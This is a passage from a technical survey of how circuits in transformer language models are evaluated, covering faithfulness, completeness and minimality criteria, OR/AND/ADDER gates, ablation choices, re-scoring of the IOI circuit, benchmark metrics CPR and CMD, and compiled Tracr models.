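| Circuit | F | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
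|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, −1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −1, +1 | 0 | No | No | No |

The circuit {A, −1} is incomplete, and removing the −1 node makes it complete, even though "incomplete" suggests that something is missing. The circuit also counts as minimal, although removing that node improves it, because the minimality formula requires only that the change be large, whatever its direction.

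The full circuit {A, −1, +1} passes every test, and so does A alone. Hanna and colleagues expected a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be "relatively unique", but that requires some limit on size, since the whole model is always faithful and complete. Wang and colleagues' version of minimality does not provide that limit in this example, because it tests nodes one at a time, and removing either constant while keeping the other changes the output.

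Niels and Iván conclude that one should test every group of nodes, not only every individual node. The pair of constants then fails, because removing both never changes the score, whatever else has been removed. The two paths of the OR example still pass as a circuit, because removing B changes the score once A is gone. Testing groups would thus remove the useless pair and keep the redundant path, whereas a search for the fewest parts would discard the redundant path too. But the test requires searching over groups as well as over sets K, which is even less feasible for 26 heads than the original test.

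Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how finely one divides the model. If one merges the two constants into a single node O, which always outputs 0, the full circuit is no longer minimal, since O never affects the score. Splitting O in two makes the same computation minimal again, although one would expect a finer division to reveal more unnecessary nodes. Niels and Iván argue that dividing the model further can make the circuit non-minimal once more. In their example, a node Σ adds −1 and +1 and passes on the sum, and they consider Σ superfluous because removing it changes nothing. But this is true only when K is empty. If +1 has already been removed, the score is 0, and removing Σ as well brings it back to 1, so Σ is not superfluous under the formula.

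All this assumes zero ablation, which Niels and Iván chose for simplicity. Mean ablation would leave both constants unchanged, so the problem would not arise. But a pair whose outputs vary with the input and still cancel would cause the same problem under mean ablation. In GPT-2 small, the name movers, which raise the logit of a name, and the negative name movers, which lower it, are a partial example.

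### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Redundant paths also affect which parts a search can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* compares noising and denoising on a node that combines two inputs with AND or with OR. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the ADDER gate, which sums its inputs, and build all three gates in a one-layer toy transformer. Two heads output constants, 1 and 1 for AND and OR, and 1 and 1.5 for the ADDER, and a function m acts on their sum x. Each version of m uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0.

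| Gate | m(x) | Output with both heads | With one head | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads active and disables one, which changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but leaves the OR gate at 1. Denoising starts with both heads disabled and restores one, which changes the output of the OR and ADDER gates but leaves the AND gate at 0. So noising reveals all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, denoising reveals all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates, and neither method alone reveals every input in a model that contains all three.

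A made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", also from *How to use and interpret activation patching*, shows that denoising may find only part of a circuit. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron fires on the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising single components identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already reflects everything upstream and restoring it alone brings back the answer. The neuron is sufficient in the sense that patching in its clean value restores the behaviour, which is weaker than being able to produce the behaviour with the rest of the model ablated.

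Most discovery algorithms use noising, and Chen and colleagues work out how each of them then handles an OR gate. ACDC cuts the first input it tests, because the other input preserves the gate's output, and then keeps the other, so the order of the tests determines which input remains. Edge Pruning also keeps one input, and the initial values of its mask determine which. EAP estimates each edge's effect with all other edges intact, so it finds neither input. The smallest faithful circuit contains every input of the AND and ADDER gates and any one input of each OR gate, so rewarding faithfulness and small size does not favor keeping an OR gate's second input.

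Their remedy is to run both kinds of intervention and add up the effects. They also compare the two searches to sort edges by gate. Edges that only noising finds count as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. They tested this on GPT-2 small with the IOI task, removing one or two edges into the same node, 30 times per node. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For ADDER edges, removing two did much more. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is nearly guaranteed, since OR edges are by definition those that noising misses. The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits, because ADDER edges end up in the wrong class if one circuit is much larger than the other. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140. Their measure of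 misalignment was acceptable when the sizes were about equal, so they used equal sizes throughout.

Chen and colleagues then compared the combined method with noising alone on three tasks, using ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning to find circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit from the model hurt performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the difference was largest for EAP. The combined circuits were also more stable. Across 30 random seeds, pairs of 1,000-edge IOI circuits found by Edge Pruning differed on average in about 90 fewer edges with the combined method than with noising alone. Faithfulness hardly differed between the two methods except with EAP, where noising alone did clearly worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity makes it hard to show that the combined method is better in practice.

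The gates found for IOI with ACDC fit the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned by hand. AND gates mostly join heads with different functions, e.g. a name mover that needs both an S-inhibition head and an induction head. OR gates mostly join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. ADDER gates contribute most to the output and often combine MLPs from distant layers. The evidence for how common each gate is is weaker than the evidence for these roles, because the proportions depend on the algorithm. ACDC returns the three types in nearly equal numbers, while EAP and Edge Pruning return far fewer OR edges.

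### Rival versions of completeness

When Chen and colleagues measure completeness, they do not use Wang and colleagues' formula. They remove the circuit from the model and see how badly the rest performs. Yu and colleagues had made the same change in 2024, on the grounds that testing every subset K is intractable and a random sample of subsets is unreliable. They score the accuracy of the complement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) expresses the idea as a fraction,

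[m(M \ C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m is the average value of the chosen measure, M \ C is the model with the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The result is the share of the model's performance that survives without the circuit. A perfect circuit has a "completeness" of 0, so a high score is bad.

This version is the special case of the original in which K is the whole circuit. With K empty, Wang and colleagues' formula tests faithfulness, or sufficiency. With K equal to the whole circuit, it compares F(∅) with F(M \ C), and a small difference means that the model without the circuit does about as well as a model with every component removed. This tests necessity, so Makou and colleagues use "necessity" and "completeness" as two names for one measurement. Testing only this value of K takes far less computation than testing them all, but it changes whether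 several small circuits count as complete.

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete by subset knockouts | Complete by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input of an OR gate | Yes | No | No |
| One input of an AND gate | No | No | Yes |
| The −1 node of the cancelling pair | No | No | Yes |
| A and B₁ from the backup example, if the task needs both halves | Yes | No | Yes |

One input of an AND gate passes the removal test on its own because the gate fails without it, even though the model needs the omitted input just as much. Chen and colleagues derive the general rule that the smallest circuit that is complete in this sense includes all inputs of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate. The −1 node also passes, even though it contributes nothing to the task, because zeroing it unbalances the sum and breaks the model.

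The last row changes the backup example so that completing only one half of the task scores zero. The circuit {A, B₁} is now both sufficient and necessary, because B₂ cannot do the task without A. But the circuit leaves out the backup, B₂, and only the knockout K = {B₁} reveals this omission. The removal test can therefore miss backups whenever the circuit contains a part that nothing else can replace.

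Yu and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small include a case that resembles a divided AND gate. On IOI, the ACDC circuit does barely better than chance when everything else is set to zero, and so does its complement, at 50.6%. Yu and colleagues' own circuit does about as well on completeness, with a complement score of 49.2%, but it is also right every time. A low complement score means little unless the circuit itself works. Yu and colleagues want the complement to score at chance level, whereas Makou and colleagues expect its accuracy to be close to zero.

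*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) defines a parameter as relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in some ablated version of the model. A complete circuit contains every relevant parameter, and a minimal one contains only relevant parameters. Completeness implies both sufficiency and necessity, because changing parameters outside a complete circuit never affects the behaviour. Minimality is independent of both. For example, the whole model is sufficient and necessary for everything it does, but it is rarely minimal.

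Chang and Bergen present this as Wang and colleagues' definition, but it is stricter. In the cancelling pair, each constant is relevant because removing it alone breaks the model. A alone is therefore incomplete by Chang and Bergen's definition but complete by Wang and colleagues' formula. The stricter definition has the advantage that only one circuit, the set of all relevant parameters, can be both complete and minimal. But finding that set would require trying every possible ablation, so Chang and Bergen recommend testing sufficiency and necessity instead.

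### Interventions that single out one circuit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the OR example to examine when evidence is enough to identify a single explanation. It treats a circuit as a simplified model used to answer a chosen set of queries about the network, and measures how often the answers are wrong.

If the only query is the network's output for a given X, then {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have an error of 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1. Minimality eliminates {A, B}, the only circuit that contains both paths, but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. The network stays the same if A and B swap places, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

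Queries about single components distinguish {A, B} from {A} and {B}. Suppose X is 0 and we force A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it contains no A to set. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when we force B to 1. Only {A, B} answers every query correctly. Forcing A to 1 gives it the value it would have if X were 1, so this is denoising applied to one node. We can also apply the completeness formula with K = {A}, which means forcing A to 0 while X is 1. The network still outputs 1 through B, but the circuit {A} outputs 0.

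*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a general distinction from this. If an explanation is underspecified because too many candidates fit the data, it helps to restrict the candidates, for instance to simple ones. If several causes are each sufficient, one needs more varied interventions. Adding queries never increases the number of circuits that answer all of them correctly. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Even in small trained networks, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits that were both faithful and minimal. If several circuits remain tied, the proposal is to report them all.

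For the cancelling pair, the same queries select {A, −1, +1}, because zeroing the −1 node breaks the network and the circuit {A} cannot predict this. The unique answer therefore includes two nodes that the task does not need. This larger circuit describes how the network would respond to interference, which is more than many people want to know when they ask how the network does a task.

### Whether a circuit should include its backups

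The right circuit may depend on the question. Chang and Bergen look for the weights that predict the next word from the current word alone, and find that about 10 million are enough in models with up to a billion parameters. Other weights might be able to make the same predictions, so the set may be incomplete. That doesn't matter for their aim, which is a simple working base to which researchers can add other circuits. But someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to find every backup, because any they miss may keep it going. Chen and colleagues suggest another use for a complete circuit. If one task uses an edge and another works only without it, knowing that the edge is one input of an OR gate shows that the first task can work without it too.

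Mueller objects to a broader version of the reply, which holds that overlooking a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search. A model may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. A search that misses redundant components would then systematically miss certain kinds of features, so the resulting picture would be biased as well as incomplete.

A component can affect a later component without having much effect on the output, and Mueller thinks the purpose of a circuit should decide whether it includes such components. In the same way, if a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives, the boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival. An earlier study had found a feature in Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists, but had not shown what produced it. Mueller repeated the search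 with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found a chain of earlier features that detect single numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Mueller thinks that someone who only wants to edit or prune the model can ignore such components, but someone who wants to predict how the model will behave on new inputs needs at least some of them.

The appeal to purpose is reasonable if researchers settle the purpose before they search. Whatever the purpose, a noising search that rewards small circuits will keep at most one path through each OR gate, and the order of the tests or the starting values of a mask may decide which one. Researchers can report such a circuit as one way the model can do the task, but they would have to look for the other paths before calling it the way the model does the task.

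## Measuring published circuits again with other ablations and metrics

Whether two cancelling constants belong in a circuit depends on whether researchers use zero ablation or mean ablation. Such choices also affect circuits in trained models, and the effect is easiest to see when researchers keep a published circuit fixed and change only how they score it.

### The IOI circuit's 87%

Miller and colleagues measured the IOI circuit again, varying three of the six choices that define such a measurement: the unit, the replacement value and the treatment of token positions. Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% by replacing whole heads with their means over three-name sentences, keeping the circuit's heads only at the token positions listed for them in the circuit.

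Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. This is surprising because edge ablation cuts everything that node ablation cuts, plus any connections between circuit heads that the circuit does not include. Those extra connections must on balance have been lowering the logit difference. Ablating with resampled values gave lower scores than ablating with means, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions also consistently lowered the score.

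With edge ablation at the listed positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Miller and colleagues find this result the most concerning because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by edges and positions, even though they tested it by nodes. Wang and colleagues might have trusted the circuit less or chosen different edges if they had seen these scores.

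The score also rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences used to compute the means; Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. It was systematically higher for sentences where the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than for sentences where the other name does.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other published circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model, and under edge ablation it scored much better with mean values than with resampled ones. The other recalls which of three sports a player plays. Resample ablation reduced its accuracy to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the corrupted prompt always named a player of a different sport and the replacement values carried that wrong answer into the run.

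Newer search methods have not removed this sensitivity. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, scored six IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, each found by a different algorithm. Three of them scored a perfect 1.000 when everything outside the circuit took values from a corrupted input, but 0.883, 0.698 and 0.217 when those values were set to zero. A fourth scored 0.894 with corrupted values and 1.000 with zeros. When they ran one algorithm on six models, the scores ranged from 0.914 to 1.000 with corrupted values and from 0.244 to 1.000 with zeros.

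### Averaging before or after dividing

The percentage also depends on whether one averages or divides first. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. One can instead divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's for each prompt, then average the ratios. An example with two invented prompts shows how much the two results can differ.

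| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%, while dividing first gives 137.5%. Averaging first weights each prompt by the model's own logit difference, so prompt 1 counts eight times as much as prompt 2. Dividing first counts them equally, so prompts on which the model barely prefers one name to the other can dominate the result. If the model's difference on prompt 2 were 0.005, the ratio there would be 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores when they divided first, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

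The circuit is too weak on one prompt and too strong on the other, but neither average shows this. In the IOI data, even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good mean. Otherwise its score may come partly from errors that cancel across prompts.

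### Normalised faithfulness and scores above 1

A plain percentage assumes that a model with everything ablated would score zero, which is often false. Many later studies therefore use a normalised version,

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

which is the fraction used earlier for completeness with the circuit C in place of its complement (∅ is again the model with everything ablated). A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the whole model.

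The baseline can change the meaning of a score. Suppose the corrupted input swaps the two names' roles, so that "John" becomes the right answer. The whole model might then have a logit difference of 3 in favour of "Mary", and the fully ablated model a difference of −3. A circuit with a difference of 0 favours neither name. Its plain percentage is 0%, but its normalised faithfulness is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5, which could suggest that it does half of what the model does. If m(M) and m(∅) are nearly equal, the fraction is unstable, and Seth and colleagues report it as invalid instead of giving a number.

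A circuit's f can exceed 1 if it leaves out components that work against the answer, as the IOI circuit would without its negative name movers. Hanna and Mueller (2024) report an extreme case in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They studied temporarily ambiguous sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill". If a comma comes next, the bill is what the politician signed, but if "was" comes next, the bill is the subject of a new clause. Their circuits consist of features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to split a model's activations into more interpretable parts.

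In the language model Pythia-70M, a circuit of 65 features for these sentences had a faithfulness of 3.48, while a circuit of 155 features for a related construction ("The guitarist knew the song") had a faithfulness of 0.20. Hanna and Mueller think the first circuit probably lacks many features that favour the comma. When they admitted weaker features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, and it took many hundreds of features to get close. Their formula also computes a ratio for each sentence and then averages the ratios, so a few sentences with small denominators may have contributed to the 3.48. They do not claim to have found the full mechanism, and they use the circuits only to study the most influential features.

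### Performance and closeness as separate scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB* that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different aims, and that whether a score of 3.48 is better than 0.9 depends on the aim. Some researchers want to find the components that help the model do a task, so a higher score is better. Others want to find every component that affects the behaviour, including those that hurt performance, so the target is 1. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has a separate score for each aim.

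Both scores judge a search method by a whole series of circuits, which avoids having to pick one size. Let k be the share of the model's edges that a circuit may contain, and f(k) the normalised faithfulness of the method's circuit at that size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

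CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. In practice, the benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and adds up the areas of the trapezoids between neighbouring points.

Here are two made-up methods measured at four circuit sizes. The first and last columns are the same for both, because an empty circuit always has f = 0 and the whole model always has f = 1.

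| | k = 0 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.34 |

For method B, the three trapezoids under the curve have areas of 0.2 × 0.5, 0.3 × 1.3 and 0.5 × 1.3, so the CPR is 1.14. The curve's distances from 1 are 1, 0, 0.6 and 0, so the CMD is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.34. Method B has the better CPR but the worse CMD because its middle-sized circuit outperforms the model. If faithfulness means behaving like the model, as it did for Wang and colleagues, only CMD measures it.

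*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from an open competition on the benchmark. The table gives some scores for IOI in GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 (half a billion parameters).

| Method | GPT-2 CMD | GPT-2 CPR | Qwen CMD | Qwen CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, searching with means | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| EAP, searching with corrupted inputs | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
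| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Selection of edges with a stable sign | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the edge scores of three attribution methods and a trained mask. The last method discards edges whose effect changes sign across resamples of the data, then selects edges by solving an optimisation problem. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) has since reported the best results on the benchmark's circuit track. Its method corrects for a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. If two positions carry the same information and each receives half the attention, suppressing one shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays the same and the gradient for each is close to zero. The method flattens the attention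 weights when computing gradients, which approximates suppressing both positions at once.

The CPR and CMD reported for one method usually belong to different circuits. For the same circuits, CMD is always at least |1 − CPR|, because the average distance from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1. EAP-IG's scores on GPT-2, a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03, therefore can't come from the same circuits. The circuits differ because, as Edin and colleagues mention, they rank edges for CMD by the absolute size of their effect, following Mueller and colleagues, which keeps the harmful edges in. A low CMD and a high CPR in the same row are therefore not evidence that a single circuit has both.

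The choice of ablation also affects these scores. The benchmark evaluates every circuit with corrupted inputs, and on GPT-2 the EAP circuits found with corrupted inputs match the model far more closely than those found with mean ablations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the search then resembles the test. The scores also depend on how one counts a circuit's size. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, so circuits made of whole nodes score badly. On GPT-2, the basic attribution method has a CMD of 0.38 with nodes and 0.03 with edges.

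Both integrals also give every percentage point of circuit size the same weight, so a near-perfect CMD gives little assurance about circuits small enough to read. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75, which is what a method gets if its circuits recover nothing with up to half of the edges and the whole model then scores 1. A method whose circuits recover nothing with 1% of the edges and everything with 2% would have a CMD of about 0.014, better than most entries in the table. Many of the circuits that people try to interpret are smaller than that. For example, Conmy and colleagues' circuit for completing years has about 0.2% of the edges.

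### The worst inputs

An average over prompts can also hide inputs on which a circuit fails completely. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from its model. They tested the published circuits for IOI, for Python documentation and for completing a year with a later one (greater-than). For each task, they took 1,000 normal and 1,000 corrupted inputs, ran the circuit on all one million pairs with resample ablation, and computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

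In the published tests, the two inputs in each pair shared certain details, which for IOI were the place and the object given. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso dropped this restriction in their main experiment and restored it in a second one.

| Circuit | Mean, any pairing | Maximum, any pairing | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
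| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If a model were certain of one word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gives that word a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 would mean a probability of 0.6%. The worst IOI case was the sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", for which the model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Even with matched pairs, the circuit confidently repeated the wrong name on some ordinary-looking sentences.

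The greater-than circuit held up much better. Its worst inputs in the main experiment were also predictable, because they mostly paired a late year such as 1694, which few two-digit endings can follow, with an early one such as 1601, which nearly all can follow. The circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases.

For IOI, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some part of the model outside the circuit becomes active when the object is romantic, because the circuit did especially badly on sentences with "kiss" or "necklace". This is only a guess, and in four of the ten worst pairs in the main experiment, the object in the normal sentence is a basketball. The dataset contains just eight objects.

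One can object that mixing all pairs is unfair, because nobody designed the IOI circuit to handle changes of place or object. In reply, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that such changes shouldn't matter, since Wang and colleagues' explanation mentions neither. That is a fair test of the explanation, but KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so some of the damage may be to predictions of words that the circuit was never meant to predict. The failures with matched pairs are stronger evidence against the circuit.

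A sample can't establish the true maximum divergence, because an input outside the sample may be worse, but it can bound a percentile. For example, the divergence at the 99.5th percentile of the sample can serve as an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove that with n independent samples and a safety margin ε (here 0.005), this bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−2nε²). An exact calculation gives 1,049 samples for 95% confidence, far fewer than the formula requires. Even when the bound holds, the circuit can fail arbitrarily badly on one input in a hundred.

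### The least harmful constant

One way to deal with this dependence on the replacement value is to look for the best value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a component's output with the constant a* that gives the model the lowest average loss on the task. They compare this with other replacements that carry no information about the current input, such as zero, the component's mean output, or its output on a randomly drawn input.

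Suppose, for example, that a component outputs +1 on 80% of inputs and −1 on the rest, and a later component works only if it receives the correct value for the current input. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0.6, so the later component always fails. Resampling the output from a random input gives the correct value with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the later component fails 32% of the time. Replacing the output with a constant +1 makes it fail only 20% of the time.

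Li and Janson prove that no replacement of this kind can do less damage than the best constant. The loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under the constants it might take, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. They attribute the excess damage to "spoofing", meaning that the replacement passes false information to later components in addition to removing the true information. In the example, resampling sometimes sends −1 when the right value is +1, although always sending +1 would reveal no more about the input. The damage under the best constant is therefore a cleaner estimate of how much the model depends on the component's information.

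Optimal ablation has shown no clear advantage on the benchmark. When Mueller and colleagues used it to find circuits with EAP, they got a CMD of 0.30 for IOI in GPT-2, compared with 0.29 using mean ablation. This was not a full test of the method, because they computed the ablation constants in advance, whereas Li and Janson train them together with the mask that selects the circuit. The benchmark also scored the circuits with corrupted inputs.

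### Reference values in a circuit for in-context learning

A circuit for in-context learning shows that a poor replacement value can completely invalidate a test. Gao and Gao (2026) study how language models learn arbitrary labels from a prompt in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. The prompt lists sentences with made-up labels, e.g. "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and the model has to label a new sentence. They measure the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

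In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads and the late MLPs, and replaced every other head's output at the final position. Everything at earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the answer from the examples but not how it processes the examples. When the replacement values were means over ordinary text, the margin for rare-word labels fell from 1.13 to −0.79. But the margin was −0.83 with a random set of heads kept and −0.82 with no heads kept, so the test could not distinguish the circuit from either. They explain that these means lie 2.5 times further from the heads' normal output than means over similar prompts, which puts the late layers in a state that does not normally occur.

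They then took the replacement values from prompts of the same kind with the same pair of labels. A slightly larger circuit of 79 heads now kept about 60% of the margin, and the random sets did far worse. The label pairs had to match exactly, because their first version mixed prompts with different pairs, which shifted results by up to one unit of log-probability.

Even then, the choice of formula changes which kind of label the circuit seems to handle better. With resampled values, the circuit's margin was 0.28 below the model's 0.55 for symbol labels and 0.47 below the model's 1.14 for rare words. The circuit therefore keeps 49% of the model's margin for symbols and 59% for rare words. Keeping no heads lowered the margin by 0.69 for symbols and 0.95 for rare words. Measured against those drops, the circuit's normalised faithfulness is 1 − 0.28/0.69 = 0.59 for symbols and 1 − 0.47/0.95 =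 0.51 for rare words.

Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words. In both cases, the resulting 189-head circuit had a margin more than double the intact model's, exceeding it by 0.89 and 1.26. They attribute this to the ablation of unnamed late heads that mostly suppress labels, and they call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The circuit is excellent by the standard of CPR but far from the model by the standard of CMD, because it leaves out heads that normally suppress the answer.

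### Whether one ablation is right

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". They support this with a small hand-built model in which the correct circuit depends on the ablation. On this view, 87% and a score above 100% don't contradict each other, because they measure different things about the same heads. Mueller and colleagues agree that the corrupted input largely defines the task. If it replaces one name in an IOI sentence with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one rather than producing the right name.

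This view is persuasive, but it doesn't make every ablation acceptable. Miller and colleagues themselves hold that researchers should test a circuit specified by edges with edge ablation, and a circuit specified by token positions with a method that takes those positions into account. Gao and Gao's experiment adds a check that applies to any task. If random heads and no heads score as well as the circuit, the replacement values are unsuitable, whatever question the researcher had in mind. The check needs only two more runs of the same test.

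Optimal ablation is the strongest candidate for a single right answer. It removes one arbitrary decision, but the researcher still has to choose the loss and the set of inputs used to find the best constant. If that set contains only IOI sentences, the best constant for a head that detects repetition can encode "a name is repeated". Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their means from three-name sentences. Someone using optimal ablation would similarly have to decide which facts the ablation should remove.

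## Models whose circuit is known in advance

Nobody knows for certain which parts of GPT-2 small find the indirect object, so when two ablations give conflicting results about the IOI circuit, there is no known answer to check them against. Researchers have therefore built transformers with known mechanisms, either by compiling a program into weights or by training a network to follow a given circuit. They can then test whether a criterion or a search method picks out the right parts.

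### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each position separately becomes an MLP, and an operation that selects some positions and averages their values becomes an attention head. The compiler converts the program to a graph, works out which values each variable can take, builds a block of weights for each operation, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each value is computed before it is used. It then gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and writes out the weight matrices.

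Their main example, which later papers call X-Proportion, outputs the share of characters that are "x" up to and including each position. The three-line program marks every "x" with a 1, selects that position and all earlier ones for each position, and averages the marks over the selection.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | y | x | z | x | w |
| Mark, computed by an MLP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
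| Share so far, computed by an attention head | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |

Compiled models are tidier than any trained transformer. Most of their weights are zero, and their variables never share a direction, so a search method could succeed on them for reasons that would not help it elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. X-Proportion still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's (average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The compressed model seems to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the compiler had given every possible position its own dimension. The program was therefore no longer an exact description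 of how the model sorted. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that a method might also fail on such models because it relies on something that only trained models have.

### An edge that carries only positions

X-Proportion is small enough that researchers can list every edge that matters, yet they have used two different circuits as the correct answer. The two differ in whether they include the edge from the input to the attention head. The head needs this edge, but only to get the position of each character.

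| Edge | What it carries | In the circuit under zero ablation | In the circuit under resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP | The characters | Yes | Yes |
| MLP to head | The marks for "x" | Yes | Yes |
| Input to head | The positions | Yes | No |
| Head to output | The share of "x" | Yes | Yes |

Setting the third edge to zero removes the position information, so the head can no longer identify which characters came earlier. Under resampling, the edge might take its value from "z, w, w, y, x" instead of "y, x, z, x, w". The two inputs have different characters but the same positions, so the head receives the same information as before and the output does not change.

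Whether a circuit meets the criteria depends on the type of ablation. Under resampling, the circuit with three edges is faithful, complete and minimal. The circuit with four edges is not minimal, because removing the position edge has no effect. Under zero ablation, the circuit with three edges is not faithful. Both verdicts are correct, and knowing the full program does not help one choose between them. Miller and colleagues write that one has to decide whether determining the positions is part of the task.

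Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three search methods on this model and on a compiled program that reverses a sequence. The methods were ACDC, Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask over components, and HISP, which ranks components by a gradient estimate of their importance. They measured success by the area under a curve, which is 1 if the method ranks every edge of the circuit above all the others and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when they ran it with zeros, but with resampled values it scored only 0.679 on X-Proportion and 0.200 on the reversal program.

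Miller and colleagues explain that the reference circuits contained the edges that matter under zero ablation, whereas the searches had looked for those that matter under resampling. When they corrected the reference circuits to match resampling, all three methods scored perfectly on both programs. This correction was the only change for ACDC, but they had also rewritten the other two methods to evaluate edges instead of nodes, which may account for part of those methods' improvement.

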